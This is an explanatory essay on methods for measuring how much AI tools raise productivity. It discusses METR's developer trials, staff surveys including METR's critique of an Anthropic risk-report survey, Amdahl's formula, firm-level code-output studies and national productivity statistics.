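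The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. It suggests that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate loss, no effect and a large gain, and the probability of some gain was about 85%. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. AI probably helped a little, mostly by getting people started and further through the tasks.

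The chat records suggest why the novices didn't benefit more from AI. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices with AI requested materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. People who used the models more didn't succeed more often at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to make this comparison. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

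Opinions also diverged during the eight weeks, as people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them and people with AI became less convinced that it had.

The trial is a poor guide to how much current systems would help novices. It began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors of the kind that misled participants, and that people's skill in using AI is likely to change. Better advice would probably help most where the models gave wrong answers. It might help less with manual skills, although a model that could watch through a camera and correct a user's technique might help there too. The researchers also switched off the models' safety filters, which would have blocked some of this help for ordinary users. No experts took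 part, so the trial can't show how far a novice with AI remains from a trained biologist.

### A trial that would test the claim directly

A direct test would start with a random sample of adults. The people in the trials above were mostly students, professionals or members of online survey panels, who are probably more comfortable with computers than the average adult. The claim is about everyone, so researchers would have to recruit people who have never used a chatbot, lend them devices and report how many refused to take part.

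The tasks would come from several fields, fixed in advance. Participants might have to work out why a clinic's waiting times had doubled, decide whether a set of historical letters supports a biographer's theory, or say whether a medical study justifies its advice. None of the answers should be available through a search. The researchers would first need to confirm that people with PhDs do much better than other adults on these tasks without AI. Cruces and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Haslberger and colleagues with a representative sample of working-age people in Britain. Education made no difference to performance without AI in that trial, so a trial like it can't show whether AI makes up for missing education.

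The researchers would assign the adults to groups at random and compare them with PhDs and with the model working alone.

| Group | What its results would show |
|---|---|
| Adults with web search but no AI | The starting point |
| Adults with the free default model | The gain available to most users |
| Adults with the best public model | What better access adds |
| The same model, with questions that a specialist helps to write | How much people lose by asking badly |
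| The same model, with answers that a specialist has checked | How much people lose by judging badly |
| The model alone, given only the task | What the model can do without a person |
| PhDs in the task's field, with web search but no AI | The standard the claim sets |

If the model alone matched the PhDs but adults using it fell well short, the shortfall would come from how people used the model, and the results from the two groups with a specialist's help would show at which step. If the model alone also fell short, no amount of training in how to use it would probably close the whole gap.

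Specialists in each field would mark the answers without knowing who had written them. AI prose is often recognisable, so an editor could first put all the answers into the same short format without changing their content. At least two specialists should mark each answer, because experts disagree.

The average gain can be large even if many people gain nothing. Suppose adults without AI average 40 marks out of 100, PhDs average 70, and adults with the best model average 64. AI would then have closed 80% of the gap, but the average would also be 64 if three-quarters of the adults scored 72 with AI and the rest still scored 40. Researchers would therefore have to publish results by education, age and initial ability, and count the people who did worse with AI than similar people did without it. The claim that everyone gets the reasoning power of a PhD would be well supported if nearly all of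 these groups came close to the PhDs in nearly every field.

Written answers can't show whether people would act on them. To test this, researchers could have some participants bring a real problem, such as a withheld deposit or a struggling shop, and check months later whether they had recovered the money or how their profits had changed. PhDs could advise a comparison group on similar problems. A final set of tasks without AI would show whether anyone had become better at reasoning or had only given better answers while using the tool.

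## How to measure the productivity gain from a reasoning tool

Researchers first have to decide what to count. Then they have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, because a programmer who has fixed a bug with AI can't go back and fix it for the first time without AI.

Researchers can hold quality fixed and compare times, hold time fixed and compare quality, or count how much work someone finishes in a week. These measures can give different results even for one worker. In an example from METR (2026), a software engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests, which are sets of code changes sent to colleagues for approval. Each document or pull request takes her an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. She still divides her day equally, so she finishes four documents and eight pull requests instead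 of four of each.

The table gives her gain by several measures. In the last column, a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one hour with it. To put a value on a day's work, METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of pull requests and takes the square root, so the value is zero unless she produces some of both.

| What is compared | Pull requests 2 times as fast | Pull requests 5 times as fast |
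|---|---|---|
| Time for one pull request | 2 | 5 |
| Time for the work she used to do | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value of a day's work | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Time for the work she does now | 1.5 | 3 |

The speedup on her old workload understates the gain in value because it ignores her freedom to do more of the work that AI speeds up. The speedup on her new workload overstates the gain because it includes jobs she would have skipped without AI, since they weren't worth five hours each. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs people do only because AI has made them faster. The gain in value lies between the two estimates if she divides her time well and knows what AI speeds up. In the last column, she could truthfully report that AI makes her three times as fast on her new workload, although her employer gets 2.24 times the value.

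She might also spend the saved half-hours testing her code more carefully. She would then finish the same four pull requests in the same time, so timing her work or counting her pull requests would show no gain, but a colleague grading the code would notice the improvement.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known measurement of task time comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

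Each developer listed real jobs they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. If so, they could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they usually recorded their screens and reported their own hours. Because they defined the jobs before the coin flip, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting one job into several.

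The developers finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. Jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. METR offered economists and machine learning experts money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted a cut of 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

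The developers had a fair idea of which jobs would be long, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the hours the jobs took, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. In the recordings, when they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why slower work felt faster.

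METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the rest. Unfamiliarity with the tool could explain the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues counter that those who had used it slowed down about as much, and that nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. The first comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also warn that the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

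METR has better answers to some other objections. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor can't explain the result. Staff checked 54 recordings for cheating and found three cases. Other ways of calculating the effect also show a slowdown, and a plain comparison of average times puts it at 34%. The published figure is lower because METR corrected for the fact that the jobs assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder.

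Two objections remain open. Developers may have done more thorough work with AI, and those who relied on AI most may have declined to take part.

METR mostly supports explanations specific to the setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects were huge and full of unwritten conventions, and the AI was unreliable. The developers were also too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. None of this implies a slowdown for someone starting a new project, or with the models of late 2026. The more lasting finding is the gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what METR measured.

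### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more than 800 tasks, using ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the current effect.

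The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they did not submit some tasks for the same reason. One told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

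A trial can miss a speed-up if developers withhold the tasks that AI helps with. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI makes 30 of them five times as fast and leaves the other 70 unchanged. With AI, the 100 tasks take 76 hours instead of 100, a speed-up of 1.32 times. If the developer withholds those 30 tasks, the trial will show no speed-up.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on another task while they waited, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

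METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", but the study calls them very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. A trial could also overstate the gain. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers who have come to depend on AI are now slower without it than engineers used to be. If so, a trial would measure a larger gain than a comparison with engineers who had never had AI, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether AI has accelerated research. METR's reasoning depends on this effect being smaller than that of the withheld tasks. That seems likely for 2025, but less so the longer people work with AI every day.

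METR considered shorter trials with higher pay, better surveys, data from developers' ordinary work, and randomising developers instead of tasks. It also considered giving everyone the same task, so that nobody could withhold the work that AI helps with most, and published a pilot of this design in November 2026.

In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants tried to make the same program for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, and allowed eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

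Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot avoided the worst recruitment problem. But it measured the gain from one model over another, so the gain over working without AI remains unknown. Researchers could multiply the gains from a series of such comparisons, but they would still need a reliable trial comparing the first model with no AI. The pilot also used only one task, whose result a computer can measure exactly, and AI is likely to be unusually good at such tasks.

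### Asking people

Surveys are much cheaper than trials. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI, but when METR asked about the value of their work, the median multiples were between 1.4 and 2. METR had expected this gap, and the engineer in its example illustrates why.

Two of the value questions should also have produced matching numbers, but they didn't. Seven people claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain.

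Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate, or too sceptical. Respondents estimated in retrospect that the gain in March 2025 was 1.3 times, although the trial had measured a slowdown at about that time. The trial covered different people in an unusual setting, so it doesn't prove the respondents wrong.

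Self-reports can also err in the other direction. For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

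In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised almost every part of this survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model did not yet have the capability, even though a 40% chance is high enough to be a concern. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the introduction to the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

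Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their replies but did not ask the eleven whose answers implied low risk. According to METR, one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that as a no.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this on its own tests and the model's months in public use. It recommended that surveys use neutral wording, include more respondents and offer an option for chances below 1%. For surveys about productivity, METR advises asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers instead of the workers themselves. This advice matters more as the claims grow. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls in October 2026 that the newest model made them up to 12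 times as fast, and that METR considered this very weak evidence.

### Quality, practice and other people's time

Company records avoid errors of memory, but they tend to count things that AI can inflate. Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies that found increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code, code submissions or pull requests. In METR's own 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code on tasks forecast to take the same time, and took 19% longer. Counting lines per hour would have made this slowdown look like a productivity gain of about 24%.

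It is better to have specialists judge the work without knowing who used AI. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes a trial in which the economist David Autor and six Google researchers did this with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. Independent lawyers rated drafts written with an AI assistant 0.34 standard deviations higher after ten days. Converting this into hours saved requires knowing how long a lawyer would need to improve an unaided draft by the same amount. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole trial. Google funded the trial and had business relationships with the firms.

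A trial that ends after a week may measure beginners' mistakes, and one that starts after a year of use may include only people who liked the tool enough to keep it. In the lawyers' trial, the gain after 90 days was 0.38 standard deviations, hardly more than after ten days, which suggests that a drafting assistant may be quick to learn. Learning to manage a dozen coding agents could take much longer, and 30 to 50 hours with Cursor may not have been enough to show what a skilled user can do.

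Poor work also takes up the time of people whom a trial doesn't observe. METR's 2025 trial counted the time developers spent on corrections after review, but not the reviewers' time. If AI saves a developer an hour and a reviewer spends an extra 40 minutes finding the mistakes, the company gains 20 minutes, but the trial records a gain of 60.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University looked for added review work in records of more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that after companies introduced AI agents, the number of pull requests rose by 23% and the average time to review and merge one rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The share of requests in which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Some of the extra time was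 probably spent waiting in a queue, so the 49% increase in time doesn't necessarily mean 49% more review work. But the companies also had 14% more of their employees reviewing code, which suggests that at least part of the increase was labour.

Bugs that reviewers miss take longer to show up. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Bugs per developer and incidents per pull request both grew several times faster than the developers' individual gains. A trial that measures only the time until code is merged doesn't count these later bugs and incidents.

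### Asking the model

An AI company can also have a model read users' conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. In a 2025 study of Claude conversations, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used this method to estimate that Claude cuts the time a task takes by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of the tasks, weighted by wages, in a US government database of occupations. Economists commonly approximate the overall productivity gain as the share of work affected times the natural logarithm of the speed-up. Here, 0.11 × ln 5 is a little under 0.18, and they put the gain at roughly 17%.

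METR thinks this estimate is probably too high, even if Claude estimated all the task times correctly. The database's tasks are broad, such as translating written material. Suppose a translator gives Claude only routine letters, which used to take up a tenth of her translating time, and does contracts and poetry herself. Claude makes the letters five times as fast, so her total translating time falls by 8%. The method would treat all her translating as five times as fast. People are also more likely to bring Claude the tasks it speeds up most, so the conversations are a biased sample of their work.

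The estimates of time may also be wrong. The conversation a model reads doesn't show whether the user later spent an hour checking the answer or threw it away. Researchers could test the model's accuracy by giving it the records of a randomised trial and comparing its estimates with the measured times.

### Why the data have to be open

A good design cannot make up for unsound data. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student in economics, released a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described how a large American company had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 scientists in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The study appeared to have what the studies above lack, including a large sample, random assignment and results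 that matter to a business. Autor and Daron Acemoglu, another leading MIT economist, praised it publicly.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It gave no details, citing student privacy rules. The paper hadn't named the company, so readers couldn't ask the company whether the trial had taken place, and they couldn't rerun the analysis because the data weren't public. The 44% figure is therefore not evidence for or against a productivity gain from AI, and any later estimate that used it needs to be recalculated.

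METR has published the datasets from both its developer trials, so sceptics can test their objections on the data. Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that it is genuine, so someone independent also has to confirm with the company that the trial took place and compare a sample of the data with original records.

### How many tasks a trial needs

Task times vary enormously, and a trial needs enough tasks to distinguish the effect of AI from that variation. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of time, because a speed-up multiplies times and so shifts all the logarithms by the same amount. The approximate number of tasks needed in each group is

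2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ (ln R)²

Here, s is the standard deviation of the log times, and R is the speed-up. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size R. If s is 1, about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as a typical one.

| True speed-up | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | About 470 |
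| 1.5 | About 95 |
| 2 | About 33 |
| 4 | About 9 |
| 10 | About 3 |

The formula underestimates the number of tasks needed when samples are very small, and a tenfold gain needs about five per group. Even so, large gains take the fewest tasks to test. A team that believes AI makes it ten times as fast could take ten ordinary jobs, flip a coin to decide whether to use AI on each, and have good evidence within days, at least about its own work. A 1.2-fold gain would be worth a great deal to a large company, but ten jobs would almost certainly be too few to detect it.

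Good forecasts reduce the number of tasks needed. If forecasts made before the coin flip have a correlation of 0.6 with the log times, they account for 36% of the variation, and 300 tasks per group, rather than 470, are enough to detect a gain of 1.2.

Assigning people rather than individual tasks to AI or no AI increases the number of tasks needed, because all of a fast worker's tasks then fall in the same group. Suppose each person does 15 tasks and differences between people account for a fifth of the variation. The required number of tasks is then 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8 times as high. Detecting a gain of 1.2 would take almost 1,800 tasks per group, or about 120 people.

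### A protocol

A firm could run the following trial with 40 programmers, or a university with 40 researchers who analyse data.

1. **Tasks.** Draw ten tasks at random from records of work done before staff had AI, and ten from the past three months. Choose tasks that a computer or a specialist can judge. The older tasks should give a low estimate of the gain in value and the newer ones a high estimate.
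2. **People.** Invite staff by lottery and treat the trial as normal paid work. They have to agree to work both with and without AI before they see any tasks. Report how many refuse.
3. **Practice.** Give everyone several weeks with the AI tool, then a few days without it, so that neither way of working is unfamiliar.
4. **Assignment.** Each person does five different tasks, and nobody sees the same task twice. A computer randomly chooses who uses AI, so that each task gets five attempts with AI and five without. This makes 100 attempts of each kind, enough to detect a gain of about 1.5.
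5. **Time.** Record both active human hours and total elapsed time, because agents may run while people do something else. Set a time limit, and count an abandoned task as having taken at least that long.
6. **Quality.** Specialists who don't know which attempts used AI apply a pass mark fixed in advance. Work that fails goes back to its author and the clock starts again. Add the reviewers' hours to the total.
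7. **Repair.** A month later, have a colleague who doesn't know how the work was done extend or correct it, and measure how long that takes.
8. **Beliefs.** Ask participants before and after how much time they expect AI to save, or think it saved. The firm can use the error to correct its later staff surveys.
9. **Openness.** Publish the plan before the first task and the data on every attempt afterwards, including unfinished ones. If the work is confidential, let an outside auditor inspect it and speak to participants.

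If the tasks take two hours on average, 200 attempts at METR's original $150 an hour cost $60,000, plus the time for practice, grading and repair. A firm can test each new model for less. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, estimates that 50 one-hour tasks cost about $10,000 per model, and also stresses that engineers shouldn't repeat a task they have already seen. The firm should keep one older model available as a fixed baseline, because each year it will find fewer people willing, or still able, to do the work without AI.

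## From faster tasks to more output

A programmer who gets her code in a twelfth of the time doesn't finish twelve times as much work, because her meetings, documents and reviews of other people's code take as long as before. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same point in 1967 about computers with many processors. His formula applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't.

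### Amdahl's formula

Suppose a job used to take one unit of time, and a share p of that time went on work that AI makes s times as fast. That part now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The highest estimates in Anthropic's informal staff polls of October 2026 were that AI made people 12 times as fast. If that were true of coding, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the same work would now take 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.542 of the old time, making the researcher 1.85 times as fast overall.

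| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 2 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.7 | 10 |

If AI made the coding instant, the researcher's output would rise only a little further, to 2 times its original level. If AI instead sped up both the coding and half of her other work twelvefold, her output would reach 3.2 times its original level.

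The share p must describe her work before she had AI. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) examines how the answer changes if the share is measured afterwards. If she still spends half her day coding with AI, her present work would take 0.5 + 0.5 × 12 = 6.5 times as long without it. As with METR's engineer, this speed-up on her new workload overstates the gain.

### When people change what they do

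Amdahl's formula applies to someone who keeps doing the same mix of work. When one kind of work becomes faster, people usually do more of it, which can make the gain larger or smaller. Suppose three researchers each used to spend half their time coding and half planning experiments and interpreting results, and all three can now code twelve times as fast.

Each of Anna's projects needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought. She cuts coding to a thirteenth of her time, spends the rest thinking, and finishes 1.85 times as many projects as before.

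Writing more code improves Ben's research because he can test more ideas, though each extra test adds less than the last. Suppose the value of his work is the square root of the product of code and thought. He then does best to keep coding for half the day, producing 12 times as much code and √12 ≈ 3.46 times as much value.

Carl has the same kind of projects as Anna, but he enjoys coding with AI and still spends half the day on it. He writes 12 times as much code but finishes no more projects than before, because he has no more time to think.

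The same tool therefore brings a gain of 1.85, 3.46 or nothing. Ben's gain of 3.46 lies between the speed-ups on old work (1.85) and new work (6.5), as Cunningham and Whitfill predict in *Formal Uplift* (2026) for people who divide their time well. Carl doesn't divide his time well, so his gain falls below that range. Someone who only counted lines of code couldn't tell which of the two had gained.

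### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. To work out how much more research this implies, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (METR, 2026) assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI speeds up only coding. If research depends on code and other work as Ben's does, eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.83 times the research per person.

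Ben's square root is only one possibility, so Kwa varied the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily coding can substitute for the rest of a researcher's job. The table shows what his model implies for three values of σ.

| σ | Speed-up on coding needed to explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
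| 1 (Ben's case) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel, as METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains. If code can't replace other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must be extremely fast for them to produce eight times the code, but each extra line is worth less. If code can replace other work, researchers spend more time coding, which accounts for part of the increase, so AI needn't be as fast, but each extra line is worth more. The effects cancel this closely only when code output rises about eightfold.

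Kwa reasons that if researchers chose to write eight times as much code, it must have been worth their time. This argument depends on them behaving like Anna or Ben, but a company where everyone behaved like Carl would report the same figure. Kwa concedes that people may code more because it has become fun, and that METR staff now generate a lot of code they wouldn't bother to write by hand.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who finished work both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the middle estimate, 1.83, leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the square root of that gives 2.1 times the research. Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times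 by mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of the code and the newer models weren't much wordier. His colleague Nate Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave a little over 2.5 times as much useful code, or 1.6 times the research.

In a 2025 post, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research took a similar view to Rush's, guessing that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Kwa still thinks the gain is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, but others at METR disagree. Research also needs chips, so its overall pace would rise by less than each researcher's output. On one estimate that Kwa cites, a 2.83-fold gain per researcher would make research 1.77 times as fast.

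Anthropic could narrow this range by sampling its code from 2023 and 2026, removing lines that do nothing useful, and asking researchers who don't know the dates how much each change contributed. Until it does, Kwa's calculation is a good guide to what eight times as much code could mean, but weak evidence that research output more than doubled.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured as pull requests merged per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI tools without limits, and the researchers regard it as close to a best case.

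The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. By this method, output in April 2026 was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI, and rose further as they kept using it.

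Nobody assigned the tools at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence about cause than a randomized trial. Developers who were about to become more productive anyway might have started using AI just then. The study found no rise before adoption, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The gain from continued use is harder to interpret, because people who write more code also use more AI. The estimated effect also depends on the statistical method, ranging from about 14% to 42% when averaged over all the months after adoption. The study is therefore good evidence that AI raised the number of pull requests at this company, but not of the size of the increase.

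Pull request counts are weaker evidence of value, especially since everyone knew that management was tracking them. Developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features per developer rose 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or introduced by AI.

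Human review became the bottleneck, as Amdahl's formula would suggest. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it kept up mainly by having people check less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality. But code that works today and is hard to maintain in two years wouldn't show up in this measure.

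A bottleneck can therefore disappear because people stop doing the slow step. This is a real gain if the step wasn't needed or if AI does it equally well, but otherwise it is a hidden loss. The company's monthly spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

### From code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the effect further, to software that users can install. It combines data on activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. The sample of more than 100,000 developers covers three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own. The table shows how much each measure rose after developers had adopted all three.

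| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

AI's effect on programming looks transformative in the top row but modest in the bottom row. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. With an elasticity that low, the number of releases would be limited even if the supply of code were not.

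This is hard to reconcile with Kwa's argument. The two elasticities aren't quite the same quantity, but if σ were 0.25 in Kwa's model, Anthropic's eightfold increase would require AI to speed up coding by a factor of about 270 and researchers to spend less than 2% of their time coding. Either code is much more useful in AI research than in ordinary software, or a lot of Anthropic's extra code was worth little.

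Demirer and colleagues also could not assign tools at random. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the same method found no comparable jump for coding tools without AI. Developers may still adopt a new tool just as they start a big project, which would inflate the estimates. That problem should affect every row of the table to some extent, so the steep drop from code to releases is more reliable than any single figure.

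The researchers then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. More of them failed to find even a small audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover them. This part of the study provides weaker evidence about cause, because it follows whole marketplaces over time and has no comparison group without AI. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

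### Pay and national statistics

If AI made workers much more productive, their pay might rise, or their employers might need fewer hours from them. To look for these effects in Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records. Chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or recorded hours, and the data ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, cites work by Humlum showing that roughly half the time people spend with a chatbot goes to managing it, for instance by checking its output and rewriting prompts.

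The Danish study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not have large effects on pay. It can't show the effects of the coding agents of 2026. Pay is also an indirect measure of output, because an employer can keep the whole gain.

The usual measure for the whole economy is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. In the United States it rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and the rise from a year earlier was 2.1%. Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

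The timing of US productivity growth weakens the case that AI caused it. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised official figures of 3.2% growth in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Productivity therefore grew faster in 2024, before most companies had capable agents, than in 2025, when the tools were better. AI may still have contributed, but something else must have driven much of the 2024 growth.

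Economists who see an effect of AI in the data tend to look at particular industries. In Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of Capital Economics points out that output in information and communication technology rose in late 2025 while employment fell, and infers that AI is contributing a lot to productivity. However, a sceptical article from The Economist, republished in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, notes that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. It also cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Building a data centre counts as output even if its AI never does anything useful, so this kind of growth is evidence of spending on AI rather than of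 gains from using it.

A real gain could also be too small to see. Suppose AI makes a tenth of all work in the economy 1.5 times as fast, and people keep doing the same mix of work. By Amdahl's formula, output per hour rises by 3.4%. Spread over three years, that adds about 1.1 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour. This would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the United States, but it is hardly more than the difference between the growth rates in 2024 and 2025.

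### The argument that gains come late

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer an explanation for weak early productivity figures. A technology as general as electricity or computing pays off only after firms have reorganised around it by retraining staff, redesigning procedures and building up data. This work uses labour, but national accounts mostly don't count the result as an investment. The official figures therefore understate productivity while firms are reorganising and overstate it later, when firms benefit from assets that the accounts never recorded. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like a letter J.

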